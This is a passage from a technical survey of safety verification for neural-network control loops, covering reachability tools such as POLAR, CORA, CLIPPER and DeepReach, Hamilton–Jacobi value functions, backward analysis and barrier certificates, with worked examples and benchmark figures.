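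**Symbolic remainders** fix much of this. The tool stores each remainder interval together with the matrix of the linear operations applied to it, and computes a range only at the end. I − 0.5I then correctly becomes 0.5I. Earlier work used the technique for differential equations, and POLAR applies it between the layers of the policy. The computation required there grows with the square of the number of layers.

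Huang and colleagues tested it on a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 control steps. With polynomials of degree 3 and the smallest starting set, symbolic remainders narrowed the final remainder by a factor of 8. They also slightly reduced the running time, because tighter sets require less computation in later steps. When the starting set was eight times as wide, only the combination of symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials at degree 4 finished, and it took 21 minutes. POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for only 3% of the activation functions in that run, but it failed without them. Verisig 2.0, an older Taylor-model tool, spent more than five hours on the first three steps of the quadrotor problem. At the fourth step, its remainders for the policy's outputs had reached 10¹⁵.

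### Polynomial zonotopes

A **polynomial zonotope** extends the zonotope by allowing powers and products of the factors ε, as in

centre + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + ε₁²g₃ + ε₁ε₂g₄ + ...,

and has a separate list of ordinary directions for errors, with factors β₁, β₂ and so on. The set of points (ε₁, ε₁²) is a piece of a parabola. Any ordinary zonotope that contains this curve must also contain the region between its arms, because zonotopes are convex. Polynomial functions map one polynomial zonotope exactly to another, although the list of terms grows.

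Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, carry such a set around the loop. In each control period they

1. pass the set of states through the policy, with a quadratic approximation and an error band for each activation function;
2. stack states and actions into one set, in which both use the same factors;
3. treat the action as an extra state variable that stays constant, and compute the reachable set over the period;
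4. drop the action again.

The second step keeps the correlation between state and action, whereas an ordinary product of the two sets would pair every state with every action. For the cart, x = ε₁ and u = −0.5ε₁, so their sum is 0.5ε₁. The push adds 0.1β₁, and one step later the set is 0.25ε₁ + 0.05β₁ + 0.1β₂, whose radius is exactly 0.4. Linear operations therefore treat old errors correctly too, and Kochdumper and colleagues credit this with avoiding the rapid growth of Taylor-model remainders.

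The drawback is that the number of terms grows. For deep networks, Kochdumper and colleagues recommend trimming the list of terms after each layer or switching to linear approximations, which add no higher-degree terms. Their method was faster than the published times of other tools on all but two of the test problems, though it failed on one that POLAR verified in three seconds.

### Polynomials for wide sets

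Reachability tools commonly approximate the nonlinear functions in a loop by Taylor expansions around the centre of the current set. These expansions are accurate near the centre but can diverge further out. The sigmoid function's expansion around 0 diverges beyond a distance of π, where adding terms makes the error larger. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the whole interval. On [−4, 4], the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is off by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid ranges only from 0 to 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is off by at most 0.00044.

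Most of this advantage disappears in a closed loop. Xie and Alanwar measured how wide a starting set each method could carry to the end of the horizon. For a pendulum and two oscillators with nonlinear damping, the Chebyshev method could carry sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor method could. For two policies on the TORA problem, the ratios were 1.34 and 1.67. On four published benchmark instances, both methods proved the specification and their sets agreed to eight digits, because the starting sets are too narrow for the choice of polynomial to matter. ReLU policies gain nothing either. In Xie and Alanwar's first closed-loop runs, the ratios were 1.33 to 1.38, but they fell to 1.09 to 1.22 once the Taylor method was given tighter remainders, so a weak baseline explained part of the original gain.

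Their TORA runs show that compounding errors can stay small for several steps and then grow quickly. With a starting set 82 times as wide as the published one, the Taylor sets were at most 1.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev sets through step 5. The ratio was 2.2 at step 8 and 3.6 at step 9, and the Taylor computation diverged at step 10.

At higher degrees, both methods failed on one of the oscillators for a different reason. Simulations indicated that the true sets contract to a point, but both computed sets exploded once the box carried from step to step reached a width of about 1. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to wrapping, which a better polynomial cannot remove.

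### Interval embedding

Some tools keep boxes because they take little computation, and reduce the loss of correlation in another way. They describe a box in n dimensions by 2n numbers, the lower and upper limits of each state variable, and give these numbers their own differential equations, called an **embedding system**. The upper limit of a variable rises at least as fast as that variable can rise anywhere on the face of the box where it equals the limit. States in the interior don't matter, since a trajectory has to cross a face to leave the box. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) states the central theorem, that one trajectory of the embedding system encloses all trajectories of the original system. An analyst can therefore get a reachable set from a single simulation with twice as many variables, provided the numerical solution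 is accurate enough.

The bound on the policy matters here as well. Consider a continuous version of the cart, dx/dt = u + w, with the same policy and disturbance. If the tool uses one range for the action across the whole box, the upper limit r grows exponentially, at the rate 0.5r + 0.1. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) notes that such global bounds disregard all interaction between policy and environment. Evaluating CROWN's linear bounds on the policy separately on each face fixes this. On the face x = r the action is −0.5r, so the upper limit changes at the rate −0.5r + 0.1 and settles at 0.2, the correct value. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses the same construction and adds splitting.

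According to *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023), the tightest embedding system uses the exact minimum and maximum rates. Its result is still a box, and is still subject to the wrapping effect. For a steady rotation, dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, the box's half-width r grows at the rate r, so it again increases by a factor of e^(2π) per turn.

The tool immrax implements this approach on graphics processors. Sasaki and colleagues describe a second immrax algorithm, which propagates polytopes (shapes with flat faces in chosen directions) around a central trajectory. They also note that immrax models the policy as reacting continuously, whereas the policies in the competition hold each action for a full control period. Its proofs therefore apply to a slightly different closed loop from the one in the competition.

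### One representation or two

A tool's designers can describe policy and environment with the same kind of mathematical object or choose the best object for each.

| Tool | Policy | Environment | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes | shared factors |
| POLAR | Taylor models | Taylor models | shared starting-state variables |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models | conversion in each control period |
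| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds | Taylor models | linear bounds inserted into the Taylor models |
| immrax | linear bounds | intervals | linear bounds evaluated on each face |
| OvertPoly | mixed-integer constraints | mixed-integer constraints | one program for the whole horizon |
| CLIPPER | linear bounds | linear bounds | one graph for the whole horizon |

Using a single representation for both the network and the system dynamics can preserve correlations around the loop, but a method designed for one must then also handle the other. CORA and POLAR apply tools from control theory to networks, which limits the networks they can handle, while OvertPoly's mixed-integer constraints require ReLU policies.

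Using two representations allows a fast network verifier to handle the policy, but converting between them can lose information. Kochdumper and colleagues criticise JuliaReach for this, since it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes. The loss is avoidable in principle. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) analyses the loop block by block, but expresses every block in terms of common symbols that keep their identity over many steps.

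### CLIPPER, a search over the whole run

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, takes the linear bounds and the branch-and-bound search of neural-network verifiers and applies them to the complete closed loop. It works in discrete time, with

x(t+1) = x(t) + δ·(F(x(t)) + B·π(x(t)) + w(t)),

where δ is the length of a time step, F describes how the state would change without any action, and the matrix B determines which state variables the action affects.

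The tool first unrolls the loop into one graph that lays all steps end to end, with a copy of the policy and of F for each step. Fifty steps of cruise control become something like a single deep network that contains the policy fifty times. The graph's inputs are the starting state and all the disturbances.

Neural-network verifiers already have linear relaxations for basic operations such as the ReLU. For the environment, CLIPPER relaxes a whole term of F, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. It starts from a grid of points p, each with a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p), chosen so that the term lies between the interpolated lower and upper values. For any slope a, the lower line has offset min(L(p) − a·p) and the upper line has offset max(U(p) − a·p), taken over all grid points. These bounds hold for every slope, so gradient search can look for slopes that give tight bounds,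 as in α-CROWN.

For x² on [−1, 1] with grid points −1, 0 and 1, suitable upper values are 1, 0 and 1, and suitable lower values are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. Slope 0 gives

−0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1.

If the tool cuts the domain at 0, slope 1 on the right half gives

x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x,

and the left half is its mirror image. The gap between the two lines falls from 1.25 to 0.25.

Treating each term as a whole is faster but less precise. Akinwande and colleagues also tried breaking the terms of the unicycle problem, which models a simple vehicle with four state variables, into basic operations and relaxing each one. At step 15, the resulting set had 3.3 times less volume, but the computation took seven times as long.

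CLIPPER can propagate bounds in two ways. In **concrete** propagation, it computes each step's box from the previous one. The old state, F and the policy belong to one graph, so the bound accounts for the correlation between state and action within the step, and the cart's radius would follow the exact rule r' = 0.5r + 0.1. But the box passed to the next step doesn't record correlations between coordinates, so the box for the 45° rotation would still end up 16 times too wide. Li and colleagues describe the same step-by-step use of α,β-CROWN.

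In **symbolic** propagation, CLIPPER bounds a later state by linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances, without forming boxes in between. Eight turns of 45° then combine into a full circle, and the bound is exact. CLIPPER still needs limits on the inputs of nonlinear operations before it can compute linear bounds for them. Those limits come from a concrete pass, so loose boxes still loosen the final bound somewhat. CLIPPER runs the concrete pass by default and uses symbolic propagation at the steps where the specification check fails.

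If the bounds are still inconclusive, CLIPPER splits the problem. A conventional verifier would split the set of inputs, which here is mainly the starting set, but CLIPPER can also split the set of states at any intermediate step. Suppose a strongly curved part of the environment model at step 15 causes most of the looseness in the bounds. Halving the starting set may narrow the set of states at step 15 only slightly, especially if disturbances have spread them out since the start. Splitting the set at step 15 directly shrinks the region over which that step's lines have to hold.

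When CLIPPER cuts the set at an intermediate step, the bounds computed for one part hold only for runs that pass through that part. CLIPPER therefore restarts the concrete pass from each part and uses the new boxes for all later steps. Each run passes through at least one part, so the proof covers all runs if the specification holds for every part. If a cut does not fall on a grid line of a relaxation, the tool extends that relaxation's domain to the nearest line. The two parts then overlap slightly, but the proof remains sound.

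CLIPPER uses the gradient to compute how strongly the final bound depends on each node in the graph, then cuts at the node with the largest value. It scores neuron splits on the same scale, so it can directly compare cuts to the state with cuts inside the policy.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the benefit of intermediate cuts on two problems, letting each version of the search run until it had created 96 parts:

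| Problem | Final volume, starting-set cuts only | Final volume, intermediate cuts too | Improvement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle (4 state variables) | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 times | 86 s → 108 s |
| Attitude control (6 state variables) | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 times | 2,272 s → 2,619 s |

The gain is modest. Volume is the product of the widths of all state variables, so these figures correspond to sets that are about 8% narrower per variable on average. The version with intermediate cuts also ran 15 to 25% longer, although both versions had the same budget of parts.

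CLIPPER outputs boxes, so it is still subject to wrapping. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA did better on the unicycle and on a navigating robot, where the set of states rotates as the heading changes.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on the competition problems. The unicycle's policy has 500 neurons, but only 7 were unstable in the first concrete pass. Most of the looseness in the bound came from the environment model, so a better network verifier would help little for policies of this size.

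## Can the danger be traced backwards from the harm?

A forward computation covers one starting set. If the result overlaps the unsafe set, the analyst doesn't learn which starting states lead there, and anyone who later widens the starting set has to repeat the computation. Backward reachability avoids both problems by starting from the unsafe set.

In the earlier cart example, x' = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. If a distance of 0.29 or more is harmful at step 3, the cart can reach harm from any x at step 2 with 0.5x + 0.1 ≥ 0.29, which means x ≥ 0.38. Repeating the calculation gives x ≥ 0.56 at step 1 and x ≥ 0.92 at the start, and the negative side is symmetric. The backward computation therefore identifies which starts in [−1, 1] are unsafe, whereas the forward one showed only that some are. The backward result also holds for any other starting set.

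### A safety value for every state

**Hamilton–Jacobi reachability** gives each state a number that measures how safe it is. Let ℓ(x) be a function that is negative on the unsafe set and positive outside it, such as the distance to the set's edge. Let V(k, x) be the lowest ℓ that the system will meet over the next k steps if the agent acts as well as possible and the disturbance does as much harm as possible. With no steps left, V(0, x) = ℓ(x). Each further step follows from the one before:

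V(k+1, x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over w of V(k, f(x, u, w)) }.

For each action u, the inner minimum gives the worst next state that any disturbance could cause. The maximum then selects the action whose worst case is best. The outer minimum compares this result with the present state, so a state that is already harmful keeps a negative value even if the agent could leave it a moment later. States with V(k, x) < 0 make up the backward reachable set for k steps.

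Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards an obstacle d metres away and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Let ℓ = d, with time steps of one second. In the first second of full braking, the car covers 17.5 m and slows to 15 m/s, so V(1) = d − 17.5. It covers another 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 m in the next three seconds, which gives d − 30, d − 37.5 and d − 40. The value then stops changing because the car has stopped. If a car at this speed is less than 40 m from the obstacle, it will hit it whatever policy it follows.

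In continuous time, the recursion turns into a differential equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with H = max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w),

where f is now the velocity of the state and V equals ℓ at the end of the horizon. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which safety increases fastest, so H is the best rate of change in safety that the agent can secure against the worst disturbance. The equation allows two cases. Either the worst moment lies ahead, and V stays constant while both sides play their best, or the worst moment is now, and V = ℓ. Unlike the recursion, the equation covers every instant, as a flowpipe does.

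The solution also provides a controller, which chooses the action that maximizes H at each state. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) points out that a system that starts outside the backward reachable set may take any action, provided it takes the maximizing one whenever it reaches the set's boundary. Engineers can therefore run a policy they don't trust and have the controller override it only at the boundary.

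### Some policy, this policy or every policy

Taking the maximum over u tests whether some policy could stay safe. Replacing u with π(x) and minimising only over the disturbance w tests whether one particular policy is safe. Minimising over both u and w tests whether every policy is safe. The rest of the recursion is the same in all three cases.

The table gives the distance beyond which the answer is yes for the car at 20 m/s. The particular policy always brakes at 2.5 m/s², and no policy can accelerate at more than 3 m/s².

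| Question | Treatment of u | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can some policy stay safe? | maximise | 30 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Is this policy safe? | u = π(x) | 35 m | 69 m | 80 m |
| Is every policy safe? | minimise | 46 m | 137.5 m | 350 m |

The car covers 40 m in two seconds at constant speed, and accelerating adds 3 × 2²/2 = 6 m, which gives the 46 m. Calculating this bound requires a model of the car and the limits of its engine, but no knowledge of the network that drives it. The bound therefore holds even if nobody has inspected the network, someone later retrains it, or an attacker controls it.

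The drawback is that the bound grows quickly. In this example it increases with the square of the horizon, while the braking distance levels off at 40 m. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) measured how many usable states are lost for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, flying among spheres. They counted a state as usable if at least one of about a thousand sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle. Accepting only states from which no control could hit anything kept 35% of the usable states among sparse obstacles, 17% in a large room and 3% among dense obstacles. In a crowded space, an analyst who knew nothing about the policy would have to rule out nearly all the states from which a competent pilot could fly safely.

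The same reasoning can also reduce the work that other computations require. An obstacle further away than the vehicle could travel within the horizon does not affect whether a state is safe. Jang and Xiao use this to build a safety model that takes as input only the obstacles within a fixed radius, however large the scene.

### A policy that misjudges the state

The recursion with the maximum assumes that the agent knows the true state, but a policy that relies on a camera acts on an estimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) handles this by fixing the policy π, so that the action is π(x + e), where e is the estimation error. The recursion then minimises over both e and the disturbance.

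For a simple control formula, the minimum over e can be computed exactly. For a neural policy, Lin and Pinto's team run α,β-CROWN at every grid point to bound the actions the policy could choose under any allowed error, then minimise over all actions within those bounds. The bounds can include actions the policy would never take, so the computed value may be too low but not too high, apart from numerical error in solving the equation.

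Lin and colleagues' first test was an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a formula with two adjustable gains turns the estimates into a steering command. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and asked how large an error the control loop could tolerate. The loop was safe when the error limits were wide enough to cover 99.68% of the observed errors. With limits that covered 99.7%, the worst case took the aircraft off the runway, although other choices of the gains remained safe. The proof doesn't cover the rare images on which the network's error exceeds the limits.

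The worst-case runs also showed why some of the gains failed. With a high gain on the sideways offset, the aircraft overcorrected when its position estimate was wrong. With a high gain on the heading, it could drift off the runway while its estimates showed it aligned with the centreline.

The second test used a rover that navigates around obstacles at night. Its position error grows by 0.1 m in each direction for every second since it last switched on its headlights. Lin and colleagues compared a conventional planner with a neural network trained to imitate it. Bounding the network's actions on a grid of 100 million points took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and solving the equation took another 20 seconds. They used the results to compute how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and switched the headlights on only when that time ran out.

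They also tried random simulation on the planner, with 10,000 runs from each grid state. It missed many of the unsafe states that the equation found. More runs would hardly have helped, since the estimates had settled after 1,000.

In a third comparison, NNV computed backward sets for a rover by running the equations of motion in reverse. Its sets were 1.9 times as large as those from the Hamilton–Jacobi method for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton–Jacobi method took 27 seconds on a GPU. Lin and colleagues attribute the growing difference in size to wrapping, which occurs because NNV reduced its sets to boxes at each step. The Hamilton–Jacobi method avoids this effect because its grid can store a set of any shape, but the rover has only three state variables.

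### Beyond the reach of grids

A grid solver stores V at regularly spaced points and updates all of them at each time step. With 101 points per variable, three variables require about a million values. Five variables require about 10.5 billion, or 42 gigabytes at four bytes each, and six require more than four terabytes. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at five variables, while Jang and Xiao put it at six. Some researchers have reached seven with very coarse grids, on which numerical errors build up quickly.

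*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) presents an algorithm that refines only the cells it has not yet classified. This saves work far from the boundary between safe and unsafe states, but covering the boundary still takes many more cells with each added variable.

Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. Training requires no solved examples. It picks random states and times, computes how far the network is from satisfying the differential equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It starts at the end of the horizon, where V = ℓ is known, and gradually extends to earlier times. The equation contains derivatives of V, and those of a ReLU network are constant on each linear piece, so Bansal and Tomlin used sine activations.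 Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations had errors about ten times as large.

They first tested it on a chase between two aircraft, described by three variables, for which a nearly exact solution exists. After 16 hours of training, the volume error of the learned unsafe set was 0.43%. When six variables described the same chase, training took only an hour longer and the result was about as accurate.

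In a nine-variable chase with one pursuer and two evaders, the network found, after 20 hours of training, states in which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other. The usual shortcut of analysing each pair separately and combining the results misses these states, because a manoeuvre that escapes the pursuer may lead into the other evader's path. Bansal and Tomlin don't expect the method to overcome the growth in difficulty with added variables for every system, but they suspect that many robotic problems have a simpler underlying structure that the network can exploit.

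### Which side the error falls on

A learned V is never exact, and Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that its errors make theoretical guarantees difficult. The direction of an error matters more than its size. A value that is too low can mark a safe state as unsafe, which reduces performance, while one that is too high can mark an unsafe state as safe. DeepReach's training penalises both kinds of error equally.

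The errors may even tend to be on the dangerous side. The true V often has kinks where the best action switches, for example from swerving left to swerving right. A function can satisfy the equation on both sides of a kink and still be wrong overall, and random training points almost never land on the kink. Jang and Xiao proved that, without disturbances, any function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere and has the right final values lies at or above the true V.

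One remedy is to aim for an inequality instead of the equation. Suppose a smooth function V satisfies

V ≤ ℓ and ∂V/∂t + H ≥ 0 everywhere.

If the agent always takes the action that attains the maximum in H, V cannot fall along its path, whatever the disturbance does. Since ℓ is never below V, an agent that starts where V is positive stays out of the unsafe set. Such a function is called a **subsolution**, and it never overstates safety.

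In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train a network towards a subsolution. They compute V as ℓ minus a positive quantity, so the first condition holds for any weights. For the second, they add a penalty wherever ∂V/∂t + H falls below a small margin ε. A further penalty keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe. DeepReach violated the conditions at 25 to 52% of sampled points, and ConDR at 1 to 3%. In the six-variable chase, the share of unsafe states that the network classified as safe fell from 1.2% to 0.06%.

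The margin also compensates for some error in the environment model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, the collision rate stayed level until the relative change in speed reached about ε, and then rose.

These networks still do not prove that a system is safe. In one test on the six-variable chase, every run began in a state from which perfect play avoids a collision, and the pursuer followed a learned strategy. Collisions ended 16% of runs without a safety controller, 9.8% with DeepReach's controller, and 7.8% with ConDR's. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, ConDR reduced the collision rate from 8.5% to 5.2%. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, since nobody could check whether the starting states were safe.

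The ten-variable quadrotor collided in 0.004 to 0.16% of runs with Jang and Xiao's network, which also aims for a subsolution, and in 0.1 to 13.2% with DeepReach, which was retrained for every scene. Among dense obstacles, however, Jang and Xiao's network accepted only 79% of the reference states. Jang and Xiao state that they do not claim formal soundness.

A bound on the violation would restore soundness. If ∂V/∂t + H is nowhere below −δ and V ≤ ℓ, then V exceeds the true value by at most δ times the length of the horizon. Subtracting that amount from V everywhere gives a safe answer. But δ has to hold at every point, and sampling can't establish that. Givens and colleagues applied a conformal method to 200,000 sampled points. With 99.9% confidence, the resulting δ holds on 99% of the sampled region, but the remaining 1% could include the states that matter.

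*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses an SMT solver to bound the error at every point. The solver searches for any state and time at which the network's error in the equation exceeds a chosen ε₂, or its error in the final values exceeds ε₁. If it finds one, training continues with extra points nearby, and the search is repeated. Once the solver proves that no such point exists, the learned V is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true one, where T − t is the time remaining. Shifting V down or up by this amount gives a guaranteed over- or under-approximation of the reachable set. An ordinary grid doesn't provide this guarantee because, as Solanki and colleagues note, it is hard to predict how fine the grid must be. The paper's worked example has only two state variables, position and velocity, far fewer than the nine or ten that made learned value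 functions attractive.

Later work also alternates between training and checking. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for violations by gradient descent and periodically attempts a proof with a mixed-integer solver. The procedure first learns the closed-loop dynamics from data, so its proofs apply to the learned model.

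### Working from both ends

Backward analysis can also work without a value function, using the same boxes and linear constraints as forward tools. The policy network is hard to run in reverse, though, because a ReLU outputs 0 for infinitely many inputs.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* computes backwards from the target set without inverting the network. It treats the earlier state as an unknown in a mixed-integer program, with the constraint that one pass through the policy and environment must end in the target set. Minimising and maximising each state variable in turn gives a box that contains every possible predecessor. The first box is usually loose, because the program has to bound the network and the environment over the whole operating domain. The tool therefore solves the program again with the box as the new domain, and repeats this until a round shrinks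 the volume by less than about 1% or ten rounds have passed.

For a six-variable attitude-control problem, the older tool HyBReach-MILP produced a five-step backward set that filled 63% of the operating domain, while the refined boxes filled 0.02%. HyBReach-MILP often reached its time limit on this problem, which partly explains the gap.

With disturbances, an analyst must also distinguish states that may reach a target from states that must reach it. At step 2, the cart may end up at 0.29 or beyond if x ≥ 0.38, but it must do so only if 0.5x − 0.1 ≥ 0.29, which means x ≥ 0.78. Proving that a loop avoids harm requires an over-approximation of the states that may reach the unsafe set, while proving that it reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal. To find an under-approximation, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues use sampling to pick a promising box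 of states, then confirm with a forward computation that all of them end in the goal.

FABRIC runs a forward analysis for most of the horizon and a backward analysis for the last few steps. The loop is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set doesn't touch the backward sets. Suppose harm for the cart begins at 0.35 at step 3. Two forward steps give a radius of 0.4 at step 2, and one backward step from the harm shows that only states at 0.5 or beyond are dangerous at that step. The two sets don't meet, so the cart is safe.

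Akinwande, Katz and colleagues compared this with forward analysis alone, using networks as large as those in ARCH-COMP:

| Problem | Backward steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, avoiding harm | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 5 of 20 | 2.2 s | 6.6 s | 10.1 s |
| Unicycle | 3 of 50 | 1,158 s | 260 s | 261 s |
| Attitude control | 2 of 10 | 5,823 s | 3,459 s | 7,350 s |

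FABRIC checked harm avoidance 4.5 times as fast on the unicycle and 1.7 times as fast on attitude control, but it was slower on the easy TORA problem. With a unicycle network twice as large, it was about seven times as fast. But a single forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so anyone who wants both would save time only on the unicycle.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, get both the forward and backward sets from one computation. Their policy and environment model are both recurrent ReLU networks, which carry a memory from step to step. They compute the set of all pairs of a first state and the state t steps later. Restricting the first state to the starting set gives the forward set, and restricting the later state to the unsafe set gives the backward set. Both are exact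 because they are represented as **hybrid zonotopes**, which add binary variables to an ordinary zonotope and can therefore represent both linear pieces of each ReLU. The number of binary variables grows with the number of unstable neurons, so Zhang and Xu limit it and use the triangle relaxation for the neurons where it loses the least precision.

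## Can a bound hold for unlimited time?

Step-by-step propagation covers only a finite horizon, and compounding errors limit how far an analyst can extend it. The alternative is to find an **invariant**, a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave once inside. A set S proves safety for unlimited time if it has three properties:

1. S contains every starting state.
2. From any state in S, under any allowed disturbance, the next state is also in S.
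3. S contains no unsafe state.

The loop starts in S, and each step from S ends in S, so the loop never reaches an unsafe state. Only the second property involves the dynamics, and it concerns a single step.

For the cart, one step turns the interval [−r, r] into an interval of radius 0.5r + 0.1. The new interval fits inside the old one, making [−r, r] invariant, exactly when r ≥ 0.2. Suppose the cart starts within 0.1 of its mark and harm begins at 0.3. The starting set is not invariant, since a push can move the cart from 0.1 to 0.15. But [−0.25, 0.25] has all three properties, so the cart never reaches 0.3.

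Looseness matters less here than in forward propagation because it enters the calculation only once. With an error of 0.05 in the bound on the action, the check still succeeds for every r ≥ 0.3. But a tool that bounds the policy separately from the environment gets 1.5r + 0.1, which always exceeds r, so it can't confirm any interval.

The set of all harmless states is usually not an invariant. For example, the braking car from the backward analysis will inevitably crash if it is moving at 20 m/s from any distance below 40 m. If the car always brakes at 5 m/s², the states where its distance d exceeds v²/10 form an invariant, because d − v²/10 stays constant until the car stops.

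### Barrier certificates

With several state variables, it is convenient to describe the invariant by a function. A **barrier certificate** in discrete time is a function B with

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x,
- B(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ B(x) for every state x with B(x) ≤ 0 and every allowed disturbance w.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant that contains the starting set and misses the unsafe set.

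The third condition is stricter than it needs to be. For the cart, B(x) = |x| − 0.3 seems natural but fails the condition, because a push can move the cart from 0 to 0.1 and raise B from −0.3 to −0.2, even though B stays negative. Flattening the function near the mark, with B(x) = max(|x|, 0.2) − 0.3, solves the problem.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition for systems without disturbances. B may rise by up to ε per step, provided that after k steps it is no higher than where it began. In between, B can climb to at most (k − 1)ε, so the unsafe states must have values above that. When k = 1, these conditions are the same as the ordinary ones.

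For systems with disturbances, Li and colleagues give a condition with an explicit allowance. Let V(x) measure how far the state is from where it should be, and suppose that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and ψ(w) is never more than ν. Then the states with V(x) ≤ ρ form an invariant whenever ρ ≥ ν/κ. For the cart, V(x) = |x|, ψ(w) = |w|, κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, which gives ρ ≥ 0.2 again.

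In continuous time only the boundary matters, so the third condition instead requires B to decrease over time at every state where B(x) = 0.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A tool checks a proposed certificate by searching for a state, and a disturbance if the system has any, that violates one of the three conditions. The policy appears only once in this problem, however long the agent will run. The branch-and-bound verifiers described earlier can solve it, but they take a box as input, and an invariant usually has a curved boundary. Li and colleagues therefore use the verifier to show that every state in a surrounding box either lies outside the invariant or satisfies the inequality. Requiring the inequality to hold throughout the box would reject many valid certificates.

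Finding a certificate means choosing, from infinitely many functions, one for which no such state exists. Wooding and colleagues note that checking a candidate with an SMT solver takes less computation than having the solver search for one. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025), a certificate removes the need to build a finite model of the system, but the main work then becomes finding the certificate. Control engineers traditionally designed such functions by hand, often starting from a physical system's energy.

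### A learner and a verifier

**Counterexample-guided synthesis** automates the search by alternating between training and checking, as CARe does for value functions. Wooding and colleagues train a neural network to serve as B in a loop:

1. Sample states and compute where the closed loop takes each of them.
2. Train the network on these samples, with a penalty wherever it violates a condition.
3. Have an SMT solver search the whole state space for a violation.
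4. If the solver finds one, add that state to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

The learner can be unreliable without weakening the guarantee, which comes entirely from step 3. But the loop may never end, because each counterexample rules out the current candidate and the next candidate may fail somewhere else. Li and colleagues add that this kind of training often needs a specially designed starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They recommend including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting model took a fifth of the time to verify.

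*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verification step. During training, the method uses zonotopes to bound B over the entire starting and unsafe sets. It also covers the boundary B(x) = 0 with zonotopes and bounds B's rate of change on each. The training loss measures how far these bounds are from satisfying the conditions. Since the bounds are sound, a loss of zero proves that B satisfies the conditions.

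A language model can also propose candidates. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write a formula for the certificate and, where the system needs a controller, for the policy. In one problem, the state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed the unit circle as the boundary, along with a simple policy. SMT solvers confirmed three of the four conditions but timed out on the last, that the state moves inward everywhere on the circle. The model then wrote a proof of that condition in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. Its first two attempts failed, and Lean accepted the third.

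LLM2Cert solved 81 of 105 safety and stability problems, compared with 63 when the model had one attempt and no feedback. The policies it proposes are short formulas, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a large trained network. Cao and colleagues also tested five earlier pipelines on the 51 problems that at least one of them supports. These pipelines solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions, because some tools accept a numerical tolerance or leave out a small region around the target state. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51.

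### Neural car control with KeYmaera X

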